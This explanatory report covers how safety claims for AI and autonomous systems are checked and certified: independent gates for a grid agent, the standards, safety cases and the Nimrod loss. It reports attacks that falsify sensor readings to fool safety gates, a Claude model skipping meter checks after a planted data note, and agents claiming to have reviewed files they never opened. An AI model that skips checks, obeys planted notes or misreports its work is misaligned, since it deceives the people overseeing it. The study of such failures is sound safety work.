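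An ordinary gate estimates the state of the grid from the same readings the agent uses, so false readings cause the same errors in both. When the readings were accurate, the gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests. When an attacker had falsified the readings from the solar installations, it approved 95%, even though it also ran the usual tests for bad data.

Xia's alternative gate takes voltage readings from four electricity meters on a separate channel, which the attacker can't alter. It adds the rise that the request should cause and compares the result with the limit. Before approving the full request, it can also carry out a quarter or half of it and compare the actual change with the predicted one.

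| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, readings falsified | Safe requests rejected, readings accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Same readings as the agent | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same, but re-reads the suspect channel | 94% | 3% |
| Separate meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Once an attacker has falsified the readings, the ordinary gate's approval is almost no evidence that a request is safe. The gate approves 95% of unsafe requests under attack and 97% of safe ones with accurate data, so by Bayes' rule its approval multiplies the odds that a request is unsafe by about 0.98. For the gate with separate meters, the factor is 0.04. That gate also rejected 22% of safe requests, which is a real drawback, but Xia had placed every safe request within 1% of the limit. Further from the limit, the gate almost never rejects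 a safe request.

The separate readings had to be able to overrule the others. When Xia fed the same four readings into the general estimate of the grid's state, which also used the falsified ones, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests. It approved 8% when it used the meters directly, with a similar rate of false rejections.

The 3.1% also comes from attacks designed to fool the ordinary gate. When Xia adapted the attacks to the independent gate, they got 87% of unsafe requests through. One of that gate's inputs still came from the channel under attack. After Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, adapted attacks got 20% through. A certifier should give more weight to the 20% than to the 3.1%, since real attackers can adapt. Even the 20% may be too low, because Xia searched only a limited set of attacks.

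Honest mistakes in the grid's records were another shared source of error. A grid has three phases, or sets of wires, and the records sometimes assign a solar unit to the wrong one. When this happened, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Separate meters reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced it to 12%. The meters helped less here because the same records also assign each meter to a phase. The trial step added almost nothing against falsified readings. A check can therefore only be called independent of a particular cause of error. In a hospital, for instance, two databases from different vendors might both depend on the same record of the patient's weight.

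### Offering a check or requiring it

Xia also tested whether AI agents would choose to use the independent gate. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, could call the gate as a tool before approving a request. The grid carried out whatever the models submitted under the voluntary rule, but only what the gate had approved under the mandatory rule.

When calling the gate was voluntary, Haiku called it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the call did not significantly change the number of voltage violations. Among 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations under the voluntary rule and 12 under the mandatory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. The gate had approved the actions behind all of these violations except one trial step that slightly exceeded the limit, so calling it more often would not have helped. Most of the mistaken approvals came from wrong phase records.

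The rule matters more with a less careful agent. A simple script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, though it also released no solar power. Careful agents can also skip checks. In a separate experiment where the models could read the meters but had no gate, a note in the data saying that verification wasn't required led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading any meters. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested skipped much longer checks without any such note. Requiring the check therefore seems worthwhile, especially as it reduced the safe power released by only two to five percentage points, but it doesn't improve the check's detection probability.

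### What happens after a rejection

When the gate rejects a request, the solar installations carry on as before. A moving car can't wait for a new plan, so its designers often use three parts: a doer, a checker and a fallback. Salako and Muhammad describe a doer that plans the car's movements and a checker that approves them, rejects them or switches to a fallback that carries as little risk as possible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the related Simplex design, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened. These designs appeal to certifiers because the checker and fallback can be much simpler than the AI they guard.

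The common-cause problem remains if the doer and the checker share one picture of the road, because neither can detect a pedestrian missing from it. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares this arrangement with one in which the checker builds its own picture. The second picture can include real objects that the first lacks, but it can also include objects that aren't there. The car may then brake hard unnecessarily, which is dangerous.

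In an invented example, 1,000 out of 100 million planned manoeuvres would cause a crash, and the checker catches 900 of them. It also raises a false alarm on one safe manoeuvre in 1,000, so the car makes about 100,000 needless emergency stops. If one stop in 1,000 causes a crash, these stops add about 100 crashes to the 100 that the checker missed. The total is then about 200, compared with 1,000 without the checker. If one stop in 100 causes a crash, the total is about 1,100, and the car would be safer without the checker.

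Designers can reduce the harm by trying gentler fallbacks first. In the system described in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the car can continue its last planned manoeuvre, then try a prepared fail-safe path, and make an emergency stop only as a last resort. The checker examines the earlier options but not the emergency stop, because no fallback remains after it. *The Safety Shell* points out that a stationary car in the fast lane of a motorway isn't safe. A certifier would therefore need evidence that the last resort is acceptable everywhere within the system's scope. On the ward, passing the case to a physician works only if one is available before the patient needs the drug.

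### Checkers that may abstain

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures what happens when a checker may abstain by returning "cannot tell" instead of guessing. It sorts an AI agent's actions into successes, clean failures and silent failures. In a clean failure, the action doesn't take effect and the agent gets a signal, so it can try again. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and nothing signals an error. Althoubi fixed the correct result of each action before running it, and so could count silent failures directly. The safety measure is the share of silent failures among the actions the checker lets through. A second measure, applicability, is the share of all actions that the checker lets through and that turn out right.

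One test concerned edits to program files. If an agent tries to replace lines 40 to 52 after the file has shifted by one line, the edit overwrites the wrong text. Edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after such a shift. Althoubi's guard instead searches for the surrounding text and refuses the edit unless one place matches clearly better than any other. It allowed one silent failure in 8,320 trials. But only 51% of single edits to altered files succeeded, compared with 98% for a more permissive method, which silently put 2.3% in the wrong place.

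In the other test, a checker examined 9,930 commands that an agent might type into a computer. It caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. When it abstained on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7% and it caught just as many invalid commands. But abstaining meant letting the command through, and none of the invalid commands in the test contained that kind of option, so the test couldn't have shown whether abstaining makes the checker miss invalid commands.

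A "cannot tell" result blocked the action in one test and allowed it in the other. A certifier needs to know which of the two happens when a medication check returns that result. Althoubi's checks also cover only whether a system can carry out an action as written, so an edit made in the right place in a patient's record could pass and still contain the wrong dose.

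## How safety standards word and grade the claim

A certifier who has logs, test results and proofs still needs a specific claim to sign, and safety standards provide one. Each of the main standards for safety-critical electronics and software defines a narrower claim than that a system does no harm, such as a maximum failure rate or the absence of unreasonable risk. Each also specifies which evidence supports the claim and who must review it. A statement of conformity to a standard may describe how the engineers worked, the product, or both.

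### Failure rates for industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic equipment that protects people from machinery and industrial plant. It applies to one safety function at a time, such as a valve that shuts automatically before a tank overflows. Suppose the tank would overflow every ten years without the valve, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

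The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers functions that fail on between one demand in 10 and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the tank needs SIL 3, which covers one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Functions that operate continuously, or more than once a year, have limits on dangerous failures per hour. For these functions, SIL 4 covers one failure in 100 million hours to one in a billion, and the standard allows no stronger claim for a single system.

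Engineers can estimate a hardware failure rate from records of how often the parts break. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same faults from the first day. IEC 61508 therefore lists software development techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. A company that follows the recommendations for SIL 3 may put its program in the tank's shut-off system even if nobody has measured how often the program fails. Measurement would be possible in this case, because about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would support the upper limit of SIL 3 at 95% confidence. A continuous SIL 4 function would need 300 million hours without a failure. The standard also recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

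People who didn't do the work must then assess it. One independent person can be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. Their assessment covers the process and the product, but it doesn't show that the owner was right to tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years.

### Cars that fail and cars that work as designed

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, depending on how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the harm). The standard's grading table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level,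 and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard for no reason. On a motorway this could kill people (3), motorway driving is common (4), and the drivers behind have little chance to react (3), for a total of 10. In a car park the same fault might score 1, 4 and 2, which would make it ASIL A. In a car with no driver, only people outside it can prevent the harm, so many hazards get the worst score for controllability.

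For an ASIL D hazard under ISO 26262, random hardware faults should cause the dangerous behaviour less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard again recommends methods instead of setting a rate. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that built the system but may work for the same company.

A car can also hurt people when nothing has broken. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. But it also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

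ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm. Its claim is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but not well enough, including when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles them | Redesign the car, or restrict where it drives |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for them |

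Engineers look for conditions that could mislead the car, such as low sun or spray from a lorry, and test how it behaves in them. They also drive it in varied traffic to find hazardous scenarios that nobody listed. Each one they find becomes a known hazard that they can fix.

ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. The maker chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a crash rate below that of human drivers, and works out how much testing would support it. A release review then recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The size of the unknown hazardous group can only be estimated, which is hard for the same reasons as estimating unseen kinds of drug harm.

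### Aircraft software without a failure rate

DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a way to get airborne software approved, assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence", which for verification means that someone other than the developer checks the work. Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of them with independence. Level E, for software that can't affect safety, has none.

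Many of the objectives concern traceability. Every requirement should lead to code and tests, and all the code should lead back to a requirement, so that the program contains only what was asked for. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software extends the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are turning or the landing gear is bearing weight. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters on its own.

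Unlike IEC 61508, DO-178C doesn't connect its levels with failure rates. It states that engineers can't use a software level as a failure rate in their calculations for the aircraft. This seems more honest, since testers couldn't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The company's verifiers and the aviation authority can instead confirm that the developers followed the process and that the software matches its requirements. A separate assessment of the aircraft covers whether those requirements are safe.

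### Standards for AI and autonomy

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two car standards to components that use AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international agreement than a full standard. The claim is again the absence of unreasonable risk, here from errors by the AI component. Much of the additional evidence concerns data. If a pedestrian detector's training pictures contain hardly any wheelchair users, the maker has to treat that gap as a safety problem, even if the detector's average accuracy is high. The maker has to argue that the component meets its safety requirements, but the specification sets no minimum accuracy.

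UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address, but does not set a pass/fail road test. An independent assessor, who may work for the maker, checks whether the case is complete and well supported.

The maker also has to choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case. Suppose one assumption is that the car loses track of a cyclist at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet's data show that it happens once in 2,000, part of the case is wrong, even if no cyclist has been hurt.

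### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. The rules start at Level 3, where the car drives itself in some situations but a person must take over in others, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that there are two parallel texts because countries have different systems for approving vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries outside that system, including the United States, Canada and China, and becomes binding only if a country writes it into its own law.

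As of early December 2026, No. 185 is not in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

*Automated Vehicles* (2026), the UK Department for Transport's consultation on Britain's own safety principles, quotes the regulation's general requirement that the system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The draft global text also required systems to be "free from unreasonable safety risks", as Consumer Reports (2026) noted in its response to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which opened the draft to comment in the United States.

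Neither phrase contains a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as avoiding any single performance threshold. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, each maker would explain how it applies the human comparison, and no method would count as better than another. In Waymo's data, human drivers have almost 50% more serious crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Los Angeles, so a maker that chose Atlanta's drivers as its baseline could loosen its limit by that much.

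Britain's Law Commissions had considered two other standards, the average driver and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The Department for Transport prefers "careful and competent" because average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, and nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. Its research found that people usually describe careful driving by behaviour, such as noticing hazards, rather than by crash rates. An assessor can observe such behaviour in a test but can't infer from it how often the car will crash.

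One clause of the draft came closer to a promise of no harm. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, quotes it as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that no driver can guarantee this, given blocked sensors, stopping distances and other people's mistakes. The word "cause" excludes some of these cases, since a car hit from behind at a red light hasn't caused the collision. But assessors would then have to decide what caused each crash, which can depend on the alternatives they consider. The Alliance would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, and the Department for Transport also considers zero collisions unrealistic.

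As evidence, the maker has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning the organisation's procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors examine;
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulations and other test environments are credible;
- a safety case for the automated driving system;
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in use;
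- a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles also combine performance tests with documentation on unreasonable risk. The EU says the documentation is needed because these systems are complex. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group said the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

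Where type approval applies, the authority reviews this evidence before sale, and other participating countries accept its decision. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation. The draft did require an independent review, but the Alliance pointed out that it didn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer could be one of the maker's employees. The physician is also relying on self-attestation when her only evidence of a check is the assistant's own message.

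The rules for assessors also have gaps. In September 2026, British officials listed requirements in No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A maker could therefore be bound by a rule that its assessor has no instructions to check. A guidance document may help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists its possible adoption for March 2027.

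The table compares these rules with the other standards.

| Standard | Claim | Grades | Main evidence | Reviewer | Process or product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A safety function fails no more often than its target | SIL 1–4 | Hardware failure data, development methods | Independent person or organisation, depending on SIL | Both |
| ISO 26262 | No unreasonable risk from malfunctions | ASIL A–D | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rates, tests | At ASIL D, someone outside the department | Both |
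| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from a system working as designed | None | Scenario analysis, tests, driving | Maker's release review | Both |
| DO-178C | The software meets its requirements | Levels A–E | Traceable requirements, code and tests | Independent verifiers and the aviation authority | Mostly process, plus the match between software and requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No unreasonable risk from an AI component's errors | Uses those of ISO 26262 | Data, tests, a safety argument | Reviewers in the maker's ISO 26262 process | Both |
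| UL 4600 | The product is acceptably safe for its stated use | None | Safety case, performance indicators | Independent assessor, possibly in-house | Both |
| UN rules | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | None | Audited management, safety case, tests, data from use | Approval authority, or the maker where it certifies itself | Both |

### Checking the claim on the road

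"No unreasonable risk" covers every mile that the approved cars will drive, but approval comes before they have driven any of them. A maker can rarely drive enough test miles before launch to establish a useful upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes. Roads also change, as they did when rental scooters appeared in cities. Approval is therefore partly a forecast, and data from use show whether it was right. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, says such data would help regulators judge whether the vehicle's safety claims are valid.

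Sandhu and colleagues report that the UN rules require makers to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days in some cases, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the conditions the system was designed for. The data recorder logs when the system switches on or off and when it uses a fallback. Around a collision, it also stores a continuous record of the car's movements and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. The vehicles must also allow remote shutdown, so that authorities can act on what they learn, and must stay off until somebody restores their authorisation.

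Consumer Reports wants makers to report miles driven as well as crashes, because twelve crashes would be alarming in 1 million miles but reassuring in 100 million. A regulator also can't compare crash rates between makers that interpret the reporting terms differently. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who went to a pharmacy for a bandage. It also noted that a minor knock can damage a sensor and leave an automated car needing a tow.

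Near misses could provide a faster warning than crashes because they happen more often. A European Commission presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs reported a test of two indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random normal stretch 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But the drivers in that dataset were human, and an automated car that reacts faster might safely keep a gap that would be dangerous for a person, so makers would have to test the indicators again on automated driving.

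### Why learned components fit badly

These schemes are mostly designed for components that engineers can specify before building them. A pedestrian detector can't be fully specified this way. The goal of detecting every pedestrian is clear, but no engineer can write a rule that distinguishes a crouching child from a rubbish bag in every light. The training images take the place of the missing specification, so the detector will probably miss any kind of pedestrian they leave out.

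Requirements are also difficult to trace in a neural network. Under DO-178C, a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and even in the small ACAS Xu networks, no single weight corresponds to "don't turn towards the other aircraft".

Test coverage means much less for the same reason. The program that runs a network may be a few loops that multiply and add. A single picture can exercise every line, so the maker could report 100% line coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures.

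The problem grows when one AI model does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing the steering angle. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider special requirements for such "end-to-end" systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its concerns include the difficulty of seeing how these systems make decisions, reproducing a failure, and finding the cause of an accident. With separate components, investigators can at least ask whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected him and chose the wrong path.

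Updates also make safety harder to show, because retraining can change every weight in a model. A model that now drives better at night may drive worse in rain. In an ordinary program, engineers can often show that changing one function leaves the rest unaffected. The UN rules are based on the assumption that a car's software doesn't learn while the car is driving. This excludes unreviewed changes on the road, but makers will still want to release new models.

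The Netherlands has proposed that authorities approve how an organisation manages AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would be practical, and it could get safety fixes to cars sooner. But the claim would then be less about the product and more about the process. Much would depend on that process, because doubts about a new version can require more test miles than the original car needed, as Zhao and colleagues' calculations show.

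Engineers can avoid some of these problems by guarding the learned component with a simple conventional checker. The checker can then be assigned the SIL or ASIL, and the AI needs less assurance. This works for a caged robot arm, which the checker can always stop safely, but less well for a car, because the checker would also have to recognise pedestrians.

### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

Aviation authorities have begun with systems that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. Also in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on AI that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance adds "learning assurance" to the usual software process, with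 checks on the data, the training and the trained model. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

Two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have also been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. When EASA made its 2025 proposal, aviation had no accepted equivalent of DO-178C for learned software. An applicant who wants to use a neural network therefore has to agree with the authority on what evidence is enough for each project.

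The EU AI Act takes in many industries at once. For AI that it classifies as high-risk, the provider has to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also document the system and its data, arrange human oversight and monitor the system in use. A conformity assessment then checks whether the system meets these requirements, and who carries it out depends on the product. Under the Act as passed in 2024, three safety-critical systems would take quite different routes:

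- For an AI safety component in an electricity grid, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration, with no outside body involved.
- The medication assistant would probably be a medical device of a class that needs an outside assessor, who would also cover the Act's requirements.
- Cars and aircraft stay under their own approval rules, which lawmakers are supposed to adapt to the Act when they next revise them.

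The AI Act's high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as the power grid, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before those dates, "conforms to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act" can only describe voluntary preparation.

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider described it in advance and the first assessment covered it. This could suit a hospital that updates its list of drug interactions every month. It would help less with a new language model, because few providers could describe in advance, in any detail, how the model may change.

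### Whether a good process says anything about harm

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, argues that regulating a process "does not establish a safety performance floor", because the result depends on the people who carry it out. But Consumer Reports, which wants stricter rules than the industry does, also considers the comparison with a competent human driver insufficient without objective criteria.

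The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how harm can occur despite a careful process. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The software met its requirements. Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Better coding under DO-178C would not have helped, because the mistake was in the assumption behind the grade.

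However, process evidence can address faults that tests are unlikely to find. Bertolino and Strigini show that, over a long service life, a high probability that software has no dangerous faults is worth more than a modest failure rate. Careful reviews and traceable requirements are among the few ways to raise that probability. Aviation also has a long record against which to judge its process.

In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight-control software could not handle one pattern of false sensor readings. This was the only known case of the failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Certification rules allow a failure of that severity about once in 10 million hours, so the accident did not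 show that the aircraft had exceeded that rate.

That record supports the process for conventional flight software, but it can't separate the effect of DO-178C from that of backup systems and pilots. The Alliance prefers objective performance tests, but these aren't ready either. It quotes the American regulator as saying that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Even good tests would cover only the scenarios someone chose, and makers could train their systems on them.

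For learned components, hardly any record connects a well-followed process with few accidents. A maker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 closely has shown that it looked for gaps in its pictures of pedestrians, but it still has to measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

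## Safety cases and outside assessors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It shows how logs, test scores, proofs and process records together support the claim a certifier is about to sign, which may not be clear from the records alone. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and it extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. UL 4600 and the new UN rules require safety cases for driverless cars.

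### A small case for the medication assistant

Suppose the hospital's drug safety committee decides it can accept one harmful interaction per 400 doses (0.25%) that the assistant marks "none found". The top claim of the safety case could then be "On the elderly care ward, with the current version of the assistant, fewer than one in 400 passed doses would cause a harmful interaction." Three subclaims support it. The table gives the evidence for each subclaim and a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

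| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The check runs on every dose the physician sees | The database server's signed replies, which match the pharmacy's dispensing record | A doctor may add a medicine after the look-up |
| The check catches at least 90% of harmful interactions | Planted prescriptions, run on the hospital's own system | The planted prescriptions contain only textbook pairs |
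| At most 2% of proposed doses would cause a harmful interaction | Pharmacists' audit of a sample of proposals | Pharmacists can't recognise an interaction that nobody has described |

If the subclaims are true and the check wrongly flags 5% of harmless doses, Bayes' rule gives a risk of 0.21% after a result of "none found", which is within the limit. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to identify which subclaim, piece of evidence or step of arithmetic is wrong.

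A defeater is a doubt about a claim, and it often starts with "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. Under Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, a claim counts as unsupported until somebody has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, with reasons for thinking it tolerable.

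The hospital can run more tests to try to refute the doubt about textbook pairs. Suppose it writes 200 new test prescriptions based on its own incident reports, and the check catches 188 of the interactions. A check that caught only 90% of interactions would do that well about 3% of the time, so the hospital could reasonably treat this defeater as refuted.

The uncertainty about medicines added after the look-up might be acceptable. If the records show that a doctor adds a medicine after the look-up for one dose in 5,000, the risk rises by at most 0.02 percentage points, even if every added medicine interacts with the dose. The total would then be at most 0.23%, which is still within the limit.

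The undescribed interactions are harder to deal with. If they make up a tenth of all harmful interactions, the risk after "none found" is 0.41%, as in the earlier example of unlisted harms. The hospital can't refute this defeater, and it can't accept the doubt because the risk exceeds the 0.25% limit. It has to narrow the top claim to interactions on its list or ask the committee for a higher limit. A physician who reads only "the safety case is complete" wouldn't know which the hospital had done.

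Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often document defeaters poorly, which makes it hard for an auditor to judge how the engineers handled them. They propose recording, among other things, who raised each doubt, which version of the system it concerned, the reason for dismissing it and what would reopen it. On the ward, the note about late medicines should include the one-in-5,000 figure so that staff know to reopen the question if the rate rises.

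### Putting a number on confidence

The hospital's top claim already contains a probability, but a certifier may also want to know how likely the whole claim is to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right on 95% of such days. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are. A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim, since "fewer than one in 400" is easier to support than "none".

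Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an advanced AI model isn't capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks even without safeguards, and the other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. They took a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold, and worked out how sure an assessor must be of each one to be 95% sure of the whole. The answer was about 99.3%, by either of two methods:

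Sum of doubts: 1 − (7 × 0.007) = 95.1%

Product: 0.993^7 = 95.2%

Multiplying the assessor's confidence in each component gives the correct overall confidence only if the components fail independently. Subtracting the sum of her doubts from 100% gives a cautious lower limit that holds even if they don't. If she is only 95% sure of each component, her confidence in the fragment falls to 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A full safety case might have 70 components, and 99.3% confidence in each would give only 61% or 51% confidence in the whole case.

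Few people could justify 99.3% confidence in a claim about what attackers will do with a new model. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. They used language models as the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may share mistakes, as the AI judges in Kohli's study did.

The requirement is less severe when several arguments support the same claim and any one of them would be enough. Two independent arguments that each leave 20% doubt leave 4% together. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility and say it remains open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would demand. They found the numbers hard to obtain, though estimating them can improve the safety case. The estimates therefore seem worth making, but the resulting percentage doesn't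 seem to belong on a certificate.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot-air duct.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review's author, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

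Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that BAE Systems, which did the analysis, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". At the handover meeting, its representatives still gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that they had finished the task, and didn't disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

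This was an asserted check. The people who made it did much the same as the AI agents that claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. The entry "open" was honest and meant "cannot tell", but by the time the work reached the people who had to accept it, "cannot tell" had become "acceptably safe". An independent adviser could have found the gap by counting the open entries.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. Their reasoning resembles that of an assessor who is so confident before testing that she calculates no test miles are needed.

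The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Haddon-Cave's speech to the oil industry, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary UK), described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. The aircraft were ageing, and the air force was flying them harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. A fleet's record in its first decades is a poor guide to a fire risk that grows with worn seals, later modifications and heavier use.

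### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

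The Nimrod fits her description well. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the team's job was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave called this an "archaeological" exercise.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team did the job badly, and that every approval rests on some argument, written or not. Writing it down at least gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. Speaking to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained of excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and "audits of process only", and repeated his review's proposal to rename them "Risk Cases". Assurance 2.0 goes further and makes the search for defeaters part of the method. Barrett and colleagues recommend including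 outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

This reply works only if the challengers have reason to look hard. A developer that writes its own list of defeaters can fill it with doubts it already knows how to refute. On the ward, the vendor might raise the problem of textbook pairs because it has already run the extra tests, but never mention undescribed interactions. Gohar and colleagues also warn that opaque handling of defeaters makes it possible to game an audit.

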